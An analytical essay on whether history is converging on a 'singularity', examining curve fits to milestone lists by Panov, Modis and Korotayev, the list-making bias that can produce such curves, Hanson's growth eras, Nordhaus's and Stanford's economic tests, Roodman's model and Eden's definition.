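The constant C shows how far apart the milestones are. By the earlier formula C = 1/(1 − q), a constant of 2.054 gives a q of about 0.51, so each milestone falls about halfway between the previous one and the limit date. Panov's 1.886 gives 0.47, which seems to contradict his ratio of 0.37. The difference comes mostly from rounding the exponent from 1.01 to 1. When a billion years remain, x^1.01 is 23% larger than x, so the effective constant is about 1.5 instead of 1.886, which gives a q of 0.35.

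Korotayev was impressed that the two constants were so close, but the constant depends on how many milestones a list contains. Panov gets from the origin of life to 1950 in 18 steps, and Modis in 24. Doubling the number of steps in Modis's list, while keeping them evenly spread, would raise q to about 0.69 and C to about 3.2 without changing the limit date. So the constant describes how finely an author divides history, and there is no obvious reason for history to fall naturally into 20 or 27 divisions.

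### The case that the curve is real

Korotayev seriously doubted these lists when he first saw them. The fits changed his mind, though he still has many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose, described and dated the milestones. The two men had used entirely different sources, and 18 of Panov's 30 were Russian works that Modis never consulted. Neither had fitted this equation to his list. Yet the two curves were almost the same, and their limit dates also agreed with the date of 2026.87 from von Foerster's population equation.

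The lists differ a great deal in their older parts. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them correspond. Korotayev found only one milestone, the origin of life, with the same name and date in both lists.

The more recent parts are much more alike, as the next table shows.

| Modis | Date | Panov | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 9000 BC | Farming | 10,000–7000 BC |
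| Wheel, writing | 2900 BC | Cities, states, writing | 4000–3000 BC |
| Democracy, Buddha | 440 BC | Empires, Socrates, Buddha | 800–500 BC |
| Fall of Rome, zero | 560 | Start of the Middle Ages | 400–630 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | Printing, manufacture | 1450–1550 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, cars | 1900 | – | – |
| DNA, transistor | 1950 | Information revolution | 1950 |
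| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc | 1991 |

All eight of Panov's revolutions since farming have a counterpart in Modis's list at roughly the same date. The two men used different books, but the people who wrote them had all learned to divide history into much the same periods. The last entries in the two lists have matching dates, even though the events have little in common.

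Comparing bibliographies also understates how closely Panov's list is linked to the idea of a singularity. For human history, he followed the periods of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. By Panov's account, Diakonov had already noticed that the periods were getting shorter and pointed to a "singularity of history" in the near future. Kapitza had proposed that each period was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. Panov thought his figure of 2.67 confirmed these earlier results, but dates based on Diakonov's and Kapitza's periods were unlikely to give a very different number.

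The pattern in Panov's revolutions is easier to believe in if something could cause it, and Korotayev proposes population growth. He reports calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the world's population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one revolution and the next. The gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. His reasoning is that more people means more inventors, so new technology arrives at a rate proportional to the population. If so, the milestones should have the same limit date as the population curve.

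This mechanism may well have operated for much of human history, but Fomin's figures are weak evidence for it, because they would come out the same whatever had caused the spacing of Panov's list. The time left until the limit date shrinks by a factor of about 2.67 at each step. A population that follows von Foerster's hyperbola with nearly the same limit date is inversely proportional to the time left, so it must grow by about the same factor at each step. Population growth also can't explain why the gaps were already shrinking before humans existed.

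Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism that could also apply to the older milestones. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, as a cart combines a box with wheels. Each new element can join every earlier combination, so the number of possibilities multiplies with each milestone. In their fit to Modis's list, each milestone raises the rate of further milestones by about two thirds. Multiplying the rate by the same factor at each milestone produces a hyperbola.

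This model works well mathematically and is a plausible account of inventions. It is much less plausible for the milestones, because one of them includes the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which did not come from any combination of earlier developments. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions, so they allow every combination. Their model shows only that a real process could have produced the curve.

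### How list-making gives the same curve

A blog post called *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives a simpler explanation. Suppose that someone wants to cover a very long history and also to include recent events that readers care about. The obvious way to do this is to use a logarithmic timeline and spread the events evenly along it. The rest is algebra:

1. Even spacing on a logarithmic line means that the difference between the logarithms of two successive ages is constant.
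2. The ratio of each age to the next is therefore constant too.
3. The gap between two events is then a constant fraction of the age of the older one.

Kurzweil's chart shows this pattern, and the derivation doesn't depend on what the events were. A bias towards recent events can have the same effect even if the list-maker doesn't draw a logarithmic timeline. According to the post, somebody in 1600 would have found as many earth-shattering events in the previous century as people now find in the twentieth, but a modern list-maker reduces them all to the Reformation.

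An invented list shows how closely this can reproduce Korotayev's result. Suppose that someone writing in 2000 chooses events that happened 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 62.5 years earlier, and so on. The gaps between them are 500 years, 250, 125 and so on. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so the rate is exactly 2/age. The fit is therefore perfect, with an exponent of 1, a constant of 2 and a limit date of 2000.

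The curve also fits milestones that are less regularly spaced. For ages of 1,000, 450, 260, 110, 65, 30 and 15 years, which I chose to be unevenly spaced, the best-fitting exponent is 1.01 and R² is 0.99.

The computer scientist Schmidhuber raised the same doubt about his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He took 2040 as the limit date and looked for great events 512 lifetimes of 80 years before it, then 256, 128, 64 and so on. Allowing an error of about 10% in each date, he found one each time, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer and the web. Those margins cover about 29% of a logarithmic timeline, so it is not hard to find something important within each one.

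Schmidhuber then suggested that such lists might only reflect how people allocate memory. A person or a society may give as much space to the period from two to four lifetimes ago as to the one from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second is twice as long. Only a few events from the older periods survive in the history books, so history always seems to speed up towards the present.

Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that printing came to the West in about 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to zero in 1540. Schmidhuber also admitted a bias. He was born in 1963, wanted to see the limit date himself, and could not expect to live long past 2040.

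### Why the fit is so good

The R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence for a law of nature than it seems, because both axes of the chart are calculated from the same dates. The horizontal axis is the time from a milestone to the limit date, and the vertical axis is one divided by the time from that milestone to the next. As on Kurzweil's chart, each gap between milestones is part of the time left until the limit date, so it can't be longer than that time, and few gaps will be a tiny fraction of it.

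In Modis's list, the gaps range from 34% to 75% of the time left until 2029. This variation is large, but it looks negligible beside the range of the gaps themselves, from 45 years to six billion years. Even if every gap were either double or half the length the curve requires, R² would still be about 0.985. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* reports an R² of 0.7 for a straight line through Modis's data on linear axes, where a few of the oldest gaps dominate.

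A later result of Korotayev's shows the problem even more clearly. He applied a similar method to the early universe, where development slowed after the Big Bang, and found a rate of 0.549/x^0.998, with an R² of 0.999996. Here x is now the time since the Big Bang. His epochs end at 10⁻⁴³ seconds, 10⁻³⁶, 10⁻³², 10⁻¹², 10⁻⁵, one second, ten seconds and so on, and he placed each rate at the middle of its epoch.

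Most of these epochs are vastly longer than all the time before them. An epoch that ends at time b therefore lasts almost exactly b, and its midpoint is at b/2. Its rate is 1/b, or 0.5 divided by the time of its midpoint. The exponent of 1 and the constant near 0.5 follow from this arithmetic, whatever happened in the epochs. Any other boundaries as far apart would have fitted just as well, although physicists had good reasons for choosing these.

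### What the limit dates show

The limit date is a better test than R². If list-making produces the curve, the limit date should be near the year the author compiled the list. (Kelly makes a version of this point in The Technium when he complains that such charts always point to "now".) If the curve is real, the date should not depend on who compiles the list or when.

Panov's own fit gave 2004, the year he submitted his paper. According to *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-Consistent Galaxy Origin of Life*, the limit date fits the present moment very well, as we would expect if list-making produced the curve. This weakens the support for a real curve from Korotayev's dates, 2029 and 2027, which are about 25 years after Modis and Panov did their work. The table compares these dates with others.

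| List | Who fitted it | Limit date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 ± 15 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |
| Panov, human history only | Reported by Korotayev | 2064 |

The date of 2058 is mistaken because Bellina and colleagues counted Modis's ages back from 2020, when he had counted them from 2000. This moved the 1950 milestone to 1970 and the Internet to 2015. Without the extra twenty years, their limit date is about 2038.

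Even so, the same list can give dates decades apart, depending on the fitting method. Panov fitted a line to the dates of the revolutions, Korotayev fitted a curve to their rates, and Bellina and colleagues made their curve pass exactly through the last measured rate. With this last method, the date depends heavily on the final gap, because the previous four billion years affect it only through the average share of the remaining time that each gap takes up. In the fit to Modis's list, that share is 51.3%. The final gap is 45 years, so 45/0.513, or about 88 years, remained in 1950, and the limit date is 2038. For Panov's list, the share is 60.8% and the final gap is 40 years, which leaves 66 years and gives 2016.

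Korotayev's method uses all the gaps, but only the last few help distinguish between nearby limit dates. With the exponent held at 1, Modis's list has an R² of 0.9986 for a limit date of 2000, 0.9989 for 2029 and 0.9987 for 2060. Adding the personal computer at 1977, as on Kurzweil's chart, would move the best date from 2029 to about 2010. The agreement between 2029 and 2027 is therefore much less remarkable than it seems, because it comes largely from both lists having a milestone in 1950 and the next one in the 1990s.

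List-making can also explain a limit date somewhat later than the year the list was compiled. Authors may hesitate to call anything from the past twenty years a major step in history. Leaving out recent events makes the last gaps longer than strictly even logarithmic spacing would, which pushes the limit date into the future.

In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues describe a fit to major changes in technology over the past 40,000 years, with an R² of 0.99 and a limit date in the early 22nd century. This date is harder to explain by list-making because it falls about a hundred years after they compiled the list. It also disagrees with the 2020s dates that had seemed to confirm one another. On balance, list-making explains the limit dates at least as well as a real curve does, but the dates are too sensitive to the last few milestones to show which explanation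 is right.

### Evidence that could separate the two

Lists from earlier centuries would be the most direct test. A good list from 1700 should still point to the 2020s if the curve is real, but to a date soon after 1700 if list-making produces it. The historian of 1525 and the list of inventions from 1906 are both imaginary, so they only illustrate the second prediction. There is one real early calculation, by the historian Henry Adams in 1909. Korotayev mentions it because one version gave 2025, close to his own dates. The other version gave 1921, twelve years after Adams wrote. Two such different answers from one author can't settle the matter, but dating and fitting a collection of old chronologies in the same way might.

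Another test is to extend the curve to a date that is not on the list. Panov did this when he used his ratio to estimate how long chemical evolution took before life began. The first gap on his list is 2.5 billion years, so the one before it should be about 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years. A more careful calculation gave 5.5 billion. But on Earth this stage seems to have lasted less than 0.2 billion years. Panov proposed that most of it had happened on older planets and that its products had reached Earth through space. That is possible, but without this assumption, the curve's estimate is more than 25 times too long.

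Besides his list for all of human history, Schmidhuber had a sequence for computing, with breakthroughs in 1623, the 1830s, the 1930s and 1990, each gap about half the one before. He tested this pattern by forecasting the next radical change by 2015. Deep learning, which took off in about 2012, is a good candidate. This one success is weak support because, although he made the forecast in advance, the event that fits it was chosen afterwards. The same sequence puts the next change in about 2027 or 2028.

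Lineages that ended long ago, or that have no special link to people, could also help, because an author has less reason to make their histories converge on the present. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* describes statistically significant acceleration in two groups of dinosaurs, in rodents and in North American horses, with a critical date that can differ between lineages. Looking back from the present can't easily explain an acceleration towards some other date. However, these results support many separate curves rather than one for the whole planet, and somebody still had to choose the major events in each lineage.

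The best data would be counts that nobody chose by hand. Bellina and colleagues examined US patents from 1800 to 2020, which the patent office recorded whether or not they were milestones. The number of patents grew very fast until about 1860 and exponentially after that, so it has no limit date. A patent is much smaller than a biospheric revolution, and patent law affects the number of applications. Still, this count shows that technology can accelerate for more than a century without following a hyperbola.

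The acceleration may still be real. The world's population and output grew faster and faster for centuries, and those measurements don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Both explanations could be partly true, with real acceleration in human history and a habit of memory that extends the same smooth curve back to the first cells. But because list-making can produce such a curve, we have no reason to think its precise shape and date reflect something about the world.

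### The limit date as the start of a slowdown

Korotayev believes that the curve is real but expects no singularity. Taken literally, his equations imply that technological change will become many times faster by the late 2020s, which he sees no grounds to expect. He interprets the limit date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of development will slow in the long run. He thinks the slowdown had begun a few decades earlier.

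His main evidence is that the world's population, by his reckoning, stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola in the early 1970s, half a century before the curve's limit date. He also cites studies of slowing economic and scientific growth. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko had used a different method to put the limit date in 1981, and he treated the years since as a period of deceleration.

Others who work with these curves mostly agree that they can't continue. Panov and colleagues think the limit point can't be reached, so the way evolution proceeds must change as it nears that point, and people may already be living in a more or less prolonged "zone of singularity". LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, also expects an inflection, and thinks slower change could give societies time to deal with the side effects of new technology. If the singularity is a zone, the limit reading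 becomes a span reading, and the date shows only roughly where the span lies.

Korotayev is right that the curve must fail before its limit date, since it would otherwise require infinitely many milestones. But it could fail without the pace of change falling, because the rate of milestones could become constant or continue to rise, but exponentially. The milestones don't show a slowdown either, since the last gap on Modis's newer list is the shortest.

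The argument from population also depends on the link between the two curves. If population growth made the milestones come faster, slower population growth should eventually slow them too. But if the milestone curve comes from list-making, its limit date is not evidence of a coming slowdown or a coming singularity, and a list compiled in 2100 would probably put the date in the early 22nd century.

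## Hanson's growth eras and the case for several singularities

Panov and Modis counted farming and industry as two milestones among twenty or more. The economist Robin Hanson considers each a singularity in its own right and thinks another may be coming. He bases his case for several singularities on how fast the world economy grew before and after each transition, rather than on how closely great events follow one another.

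Hanson at first described a single singularity. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* includes a 1998 essay in which the economy has one slow and one fast mode of growth, and historical trends suggest a switch in about a century and a half. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that the world had already been through at least two such switches and that they "constituted singularities".

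### Eras of steady growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, starting two million years ago. Until the last few centuries, most people lived close to subsistence, so the older figures are essentially estimates of population. Three exponential growth processes described the series well. The table gives his preferred fit, with the growth of animal brains added for comparison.

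| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time is the pace that industry would reach once it had fully taken over. The world economy was doubling only about every 15 years, because in this fit the change from farming to industry is slow and doesn't reach its halfway point until 2020. Hanson used the 15-year figure in the 2008 article, which makes the last speed-up 60-fold.

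Hanson attributes exponential growth within an era to two competing effects. A larger economy tries more innovations, which speeds growth up, but innovators also use up the easy ideas, which slows it down. If the two effects balance, the growth rate stays constant. The article doesn't explain why they would balance for thousands of years, but growth from 1950 to 2003 was fairly steady despite enormous technical change.

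A new era starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Suppose an old economy of size 100 doubles every 900 years, and a new sector of size 1 doubles every 15 years. The total grows by about 0.1% in the first year, by 2.3% a year after a century, when the two parts are about equal, and by 4.2% a year after 150 years. The total can never grow faster than its fastest part, here 4.7% a year, so it never becomes infinite, although growth accelerates throughout and an observer might fit a hyperbola to it.

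Hanson therefore uses "singularity" to mean "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", with very rapid change afterwards, rather than in the mathematical sense. He points out that each switch took much less time than one doubling under the old regime. The world economy had been doubling every quarter of a million years before farming took over in a few millennia, and every 900 years before industry took over in a few centuries. These singularities lasted many lifetimes and were short only compared with the eras they ended.

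Very few innovations pass this test. Hanson thinks that whatever caused the two switches was far more powerful than fire, writing or computers, since most innovations leave the growth rate of their era unchanged. Most milestones on Modis's and Panov's lists would therefore not be singularities.

### How many there have been

Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas titled a 2011 paper *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* Grinin lists it among the discussions of Kurzweil's singularity in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*. Answering "how many" requires a rule for counting singularities, and even Hanson's rule gives more than one number.

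Hanson's first attempt added exponentials together and needed four of them. The extra one, with a doubling time of 58 years, was the largest from 1730 to 1903. It split the Industrial Revolution into two jumps in growth rate, one about 15-fold and the other about fourfold. Hanson found this extra era hard to interpret and suspected that it served only to make the transition gradual enough.

Hanson then replaced the sum x + y of an old and a new economy with (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which equals the sum when a = 1. When a is large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so the switch is sharp. When a is close to 0, the switch is very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming. With this formula, the extra era disappears and the average error barely changes, from 1.8% to 1.7%. So whether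 industry arrived in one singularity or two depends on the formula that joins the eras.

Hanson suggests there may have been two earlier singularities, one when animal brains began to grow and one when the first humans appeared. The next would then be the fifth instead of the third. He calls this part very speculative, and it tracks the growth of the universe or the largest brain in these older eras, rather than the growth of an economy.

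### The next era

If the next speed-up matches one of the three in the table, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode has almost no effect in 2040 and raises the growth rate by 6% in 2041 (from 4% to 4.24%, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The 2008 article puts the next doubling time at a week to a month, by applying speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold to an economy that doubles every 15 years. Those figures give three weeks to three months. Applying the same speed-ups to the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years gives roughly a week to a month.

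Hanson expects the cause to be machines that replace human labour. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, whereas even a huge advance in farming or transport would improve only a small part of the economy. Machines that do most mental work about as well as people would be enough, even without superintelligence, because factories could make them much faster than parents can raise children. His best guess was that these machines would be computer copies of human brains.

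The forecast of a doubling time of weeks depends on the choice of formula. With the simple sum of exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years, because that fit includes the fourfold jump of 1903. The simple sum did better in Hanson's own test, in which he fitted both formulas to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold over that century, while the sum forecast 35-fold growth and the preferred formula 22-fold.

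Growth since then has also counted against the preferred formula. Its constants imply that world product should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that it took the whole 19 years to double. Hanson also became less confident. In the 2000 revision he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but in the abstract of a later version he described the evidence as only "weakly" suggesting that a faster mode might appear.

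Hanson estimated when the next era would begin by comparing the number of doublings in each past era. Hunting had nine and farming had seven. Industry had already had ten by 2008, so by that count the next era is overdue. The growth of brains had sixteen, and if industry lasts as many, the next era would begin in about 2075. His calculations give dates from 1963 to 2162, a wide range that is to be expected with only two or three past cases.

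An endless series of eras would reach infinity in a finite time, although no single era does. Suppose each era is 60 times faster than the last and lasts ten doublings. The era after ours would double every three months and last two and a half years. The one after that would last about 15 days, and all the remaining eras together would take about six hours. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump. The plural reading therefore avoids a limit date only if the series of singularities ends.

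### Whether irreversible change can single out one event

Farming meets Kurzweil's requirement that human life be "irreversibly transformed". By Hanson's figures, about four million people lived by hunting and gathering when farming began. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives a population of about 580 million for 1693, before industry. If foraging could feed only about four million people, a return to it in 1693 would have starved more than 99% of the population.

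Industry is a similar case. The curve that fits the population before 1700, extended to today, gives only 0.8 billion people, while the actual population is more than eight billion. This projection is at best a rough guide to how many people a world without industry could feed, but most people now alive probably could not go back to such a world.

Neither change was irreversible when it began. The first farmers could have returned to foraging, and perhaps some did. In Hanson's simple sum, farming and foraging contribute equally in about 4700 BC, thousands of years after the first farms. By then the world had about twice as many people as foraging alone would have supported, so about half of them could not have returned to it. A transition can therefore become irreversible long after it begins.

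So irreversibility can't single out one event. The transitions to farming and industry both meet that criterion, but so do many events that nobody would call a singularity, such as the extinction of the dodo, which is harder to undo than the Industrial Revolution. To identify a single event, a definition needs a feature that farming and industry lack. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) provides one by describing the singularity as a state in which the economy and civilisation no longer need human input. Farms and factories have always needed people, so neither of the earlier transitions qualifies.

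Another way to single out an event is to ask which transition comes last. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) argues that industry began a terminal phase of human existence. The argument uses the hard-steps model, in which intelligent life has to get through a few very unlikely stages. On that view, industry would be special because of what follows it, and the decisive break would have happened more than two centuries ago.

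If no such feature holds up, there could be several singularities, and people who ask when "the singularity" will come would have to say which one they mean. They would also have to give up the claim that nothing in the past resembles it, which Vinge relied on when he said that the old models must be discarded. But past transitions would then offer some evidence of how large and how sudden the next might be. Vinge could answer that foragers and farmers had the same kind of mind, and that a forager could have learned to farm. He compared the singularity to the rise of human life, not to farming, so his standard already excluded both of Hanson's best-supported cases.

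### Nordhaus's tests for a single economic singularity

Other economists use "singularity" for one future event. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) defines it as the point when information technology and artificial intelligence cross some boundary, after which economic growth rises rapidly as improvements cascade through the economy. Growth also rose rapidly after the Industrial Revolution, which falls outside this definition mainly because Nordhaus specifies those technologies.

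Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for signs that the boundary was near. If machines were about to take over production, for example, the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software) should receive a rising share of income, eventually close to 100%. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of his paper, lists six such tests. In 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adopted some of them for a tracker that the lab updates every month. The table compares the results.

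| Expected sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | Growth was slowing | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income nears 100% | Rising, about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Information technology dominates capital | Rising, over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Capital grows relative to output | Slowly falling | Dropped |
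| Capital becomes very cheap | Falling slowly, except computers | Not tracked |
| Wages grow faster | Growth was slowing | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The two indicators that were moving toward it would take a century or more to get there at their current pace, and the others were moving in the wrong direction or too slowly.

One of the failed tests, the ratio of capital to output, may have been the wrong one to use. The Stanford researchers dropped it because the ratio could move in either direction. Firms might build up certain kinds of capital early on, which would raise it, but in an economy of self-improving machines each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more, which would lower it. A slow fall in the ratio is therefore weak evidence either way.

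The Stanford tracker has twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence". If nothing had changed, their thresholds would still produce about 0.6 strong results and 1.8 mild ones on average, so the actual counts are somewhat high. But several indicators measure closely related things, so they can easily rise together.

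The two strong results, for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are also less dramatic than they sound, because both indicators were continuing old upward trends. The tracker compares recent values with a level held flat from 2010, so continuing such a trend can be enough to count as strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity, which is what "singularity" refers to here, showed no break.

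Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer the future from what companies are spending. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In the model, spending on this scale makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7, perhaps more than once. The spending is evidence of what the firms expect, and they could be wrong. Even if they are right, each boom would raise productivity once in one sector, whereas Hanson's transitions multiplied the growth rate of the whole economy by 60 or more.

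None of these tests would give much warning of the kind of transition Hanson describes. In his 2008 article, an economy that followed the path of the Industrial Revolution would start doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. A century-long extrapolation of capital's share assumes that no such transition begins during that century. Even if the tests show no sign that a new era has started, they can't rule out one starting ten years from now.

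### Separate eras or one curve

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used much the same record to support a single accelerating curve. He estimated world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found that a power law, a close relative of von Foerster's hyperbola, fitted it very well. On his chart the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle ripples" on a single rising curve, which goes to infinity in 2047.

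His explanation needs no new modes of growth. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in each generation. Output is in proportion to the first three inputs taken together, and in proportion to technology as well. If each input grows by the amount of output in the previous generation, the sequence runs like this:

1. Each input rises from 1 to 2, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4.
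2. Each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, so output rises to 6 × 6 = 36.
3. Each input rises by 36, from 6 to 42, so output rises to 42 × 42 = 1,764.

Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Technology speeds up growth because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. If technology stayed at 1, output would only double each generation, which is exponential growth.

Roodman also added random shocks to the curve and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Starting from 2019, the median estimate for the year of infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it was practically zero. He didn't believe output would become infinite. Real innovations take time to spread, and when he added natural resources that the economy could exhaust, output shot up and then collapsed. He read the result as a sign that growth is unstable and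 could surge or collapse.

Hanson also tried a single hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his eras model. But the eras model was bound to fit better because it has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three. The limit date is also as sensitive to the latest data as it was for the milestone lists. Roodman's series, which ends about two decades after Hanson's, puts the date 43 years later, in 2047.

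Roodman's own check is a fairer comparison. For each of 14 dates since 1600, he fitted his model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the results should be scattered evenly across the percentiles. Instead, output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, while the four values since 1990 were all low. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model implies. This is the pattern one would expect from Hanson's eras, at least for industry.

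For farming, the evidence is too thin to decide. Roodman's first two data points are for 10,000 and 5000 BCE, so nearly the whole transition falls between them, and he has no earlier data. Hanson's era of hunting depends on three population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million in 750,000 BCE and four million in 10,000 BCE. The population doubled about every 220,000 years between the first two estimates and about every 250,000 years between the last two, which looks like steady exponential growth.

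However, the middle estimate is for some time between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC, and Hanson simply put it halfway. If it belongs at the later end, the doubling time falls from about 270,000 years to 160,000, and growth was already accelerating before farming. If it belongs at the earlier end, the doubling time rises from about 180,000 years to 330,000, and growth was slowing down. The genetic study behind these figures only failed to reject exponential growth. Whether hunting was an era of steady growth or part of a longer acceleration can therefore depend on one uncertain date.

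The physicist Victor Yakovenko finds something in between. In his fits, the population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then faster than exponentially until about 1700. Its speed of growth then roughly quadrupled, and it followed a hyperbola until 2000, when it began to fall below the curve. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels. His fits therefore support a break at industry, but not a steady growth rate throughout the farming era.

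His curves also give different limit dates depending on the period they fit. The curve for population before 1700 goes to infinity in 3130, and the curve for later population goes to infinity in 2030. By these fits, the Industrial Revolution brought the limit date forward by 1,100 years. Someone could call the Industrial Revolution a singularity because it changed the growth law. Reserving the word for the infinity in either law is a different use.

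The choice of reading also affects what growth to expect in the future. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that if a new mode of growth caused the modern speed-up, an even faster mode might follow. Several decades of steady growth would then be no reason to expect steady growth to continue, since it is normal within an era, whereas the same decades would be evidence against a single curve. One participant in the forum discussion of Nordhaus thought the recent stagnation should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years.

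The number of singularities depends on which model of growth is used. If growth follows a single hyperbola, there is one singularity, in the future, and farming and industry are only steps towards it. A model with separate eras puts at least two singularities in the past and gives no date for the next. The historical record favours a break at industry, which makes it reasonable to speak of several singularities, but it has too few early data points to establish a general law of eras.

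### Looser plurals

*Save 2050* (2026) uses the plural "singularities" but stays close to the mathematical meaning. It discusses possible singularities in AI, cities and economic output. Larger cities innovate faster, and in one model this makes their growth approach infinity at a finite date. Cities and AI both increase economic output, which pays for more AI, so the singularities might fall in the same period, though nobody has established that they will. Hanson's transitions don't count as singularities in this sense because they involve no infinity.

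The writer Calum Chace distinguishes a technological singularity from an economic one. In *Two Singularities*, he worries about what could replace capitalism and liberal democracy once machines do most of the work. His economic singularity is the end of a social order and, unlike Nordhaus's, could happen even if growth stayed at 3% a year.

*The Six Singularities (There's Not Just One)* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2024) gives a longer list from the AI executive Daniel Hulme, who names political, environmental, social, technological, legal and economic singularities. By January 2026 he had added an ethical one, according to AI Magazine (2026). The social singularity comes when people cure death, and the ethical one when machines become conscious and deserve moral consideration. The technological one is an intelligence a million times more powerful than human minds.

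Each of these events would cross a threshold that overturns the assumptions of a whole area of life. They share no growth law, and a cure for death might even slow the economy. The word "singularity" still excludes gradual improvements, such as another few years of life expectancy, and new products that mainly change one industry.

The loosest use of the word comes from Singularity University, an education company that, according to an article in Mindplex, applies it to almost any rapid disruption, such as the replacement of film by digital photography. That change was fast and surprised many people in the industry, but it did not alter the growth of the world economy, and people who prefer film can still buy it.

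## Eden's three-part definition and its rivals

The term "singularity" is of little use in an argument when it covers both superintelligence and the end of photographic film. Eden tried to narrow the term in 2016, after several years of collecting papers on the singularity and replies from critics. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity expected by the middle of this century shares three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

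### What each part rules out

Eden defines superintelligence as a level of intelligence so high that IQ and similar measures become meaningless. Either machines or technologically enhanced people could reach it. This part of the definition excludes the rise of farming and industry, so it rules out Hanson's claim that there have already been several singularities. It also excludes Hanson's next era, which needs only machines that do most mental work about as well as people, even though Eden lists Hanson among the writers who developed the idea and meant to cover his account.

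The acceleration requirement excludes much less. Eden accepts growth in intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or energy use, as well as shrinking gaps between milestones. Milestones are therefore one possible kind of evidence for acceleration, but they aren't singularities themselves and don't fix a date for one. Eden also includes Kurzweil, who forecasts exponential growth, so growth at a constant percentage rate must count as acceleration. A savings account at 1% interest accelerates in this sense, because each year's interest is slightly larger than the last.

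Discontinuity must therefore be what distinguishes a singularity from ordinary progress. Eden describes it as a turning point in history that could last a few hours or span decades.

In mathematics, a discontinuity is typically a jump from one value to another with nothing in between, and a change that takes even an hour is continuous. Historians, however, call the French Revolution a break even though it lasted about ten years, because the order it ended had lasted for centuries. A break in this looser sense can take decades if it interrupts something much longer, but Eden does not say how much longer.

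Each of the past transitions Hanson describes took less time than the old economy took to double, which suggests a standard for how fast a singularity must be. World product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so by that standard a transition that began now and took thirty years would be too slow to count.

A discontinuity could also be a sudden change in the growth rate, without a jump in the quantity itself. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year until 2040 and by 10% a year afterwards. By 2070, it is about seven times as large as it would have been at 3%. The break has a date, even though its effects take decades to appear. Eden lets the discontinuity itself last for decades, so this would be a good repair to his definition, but it isn't what he wrote.

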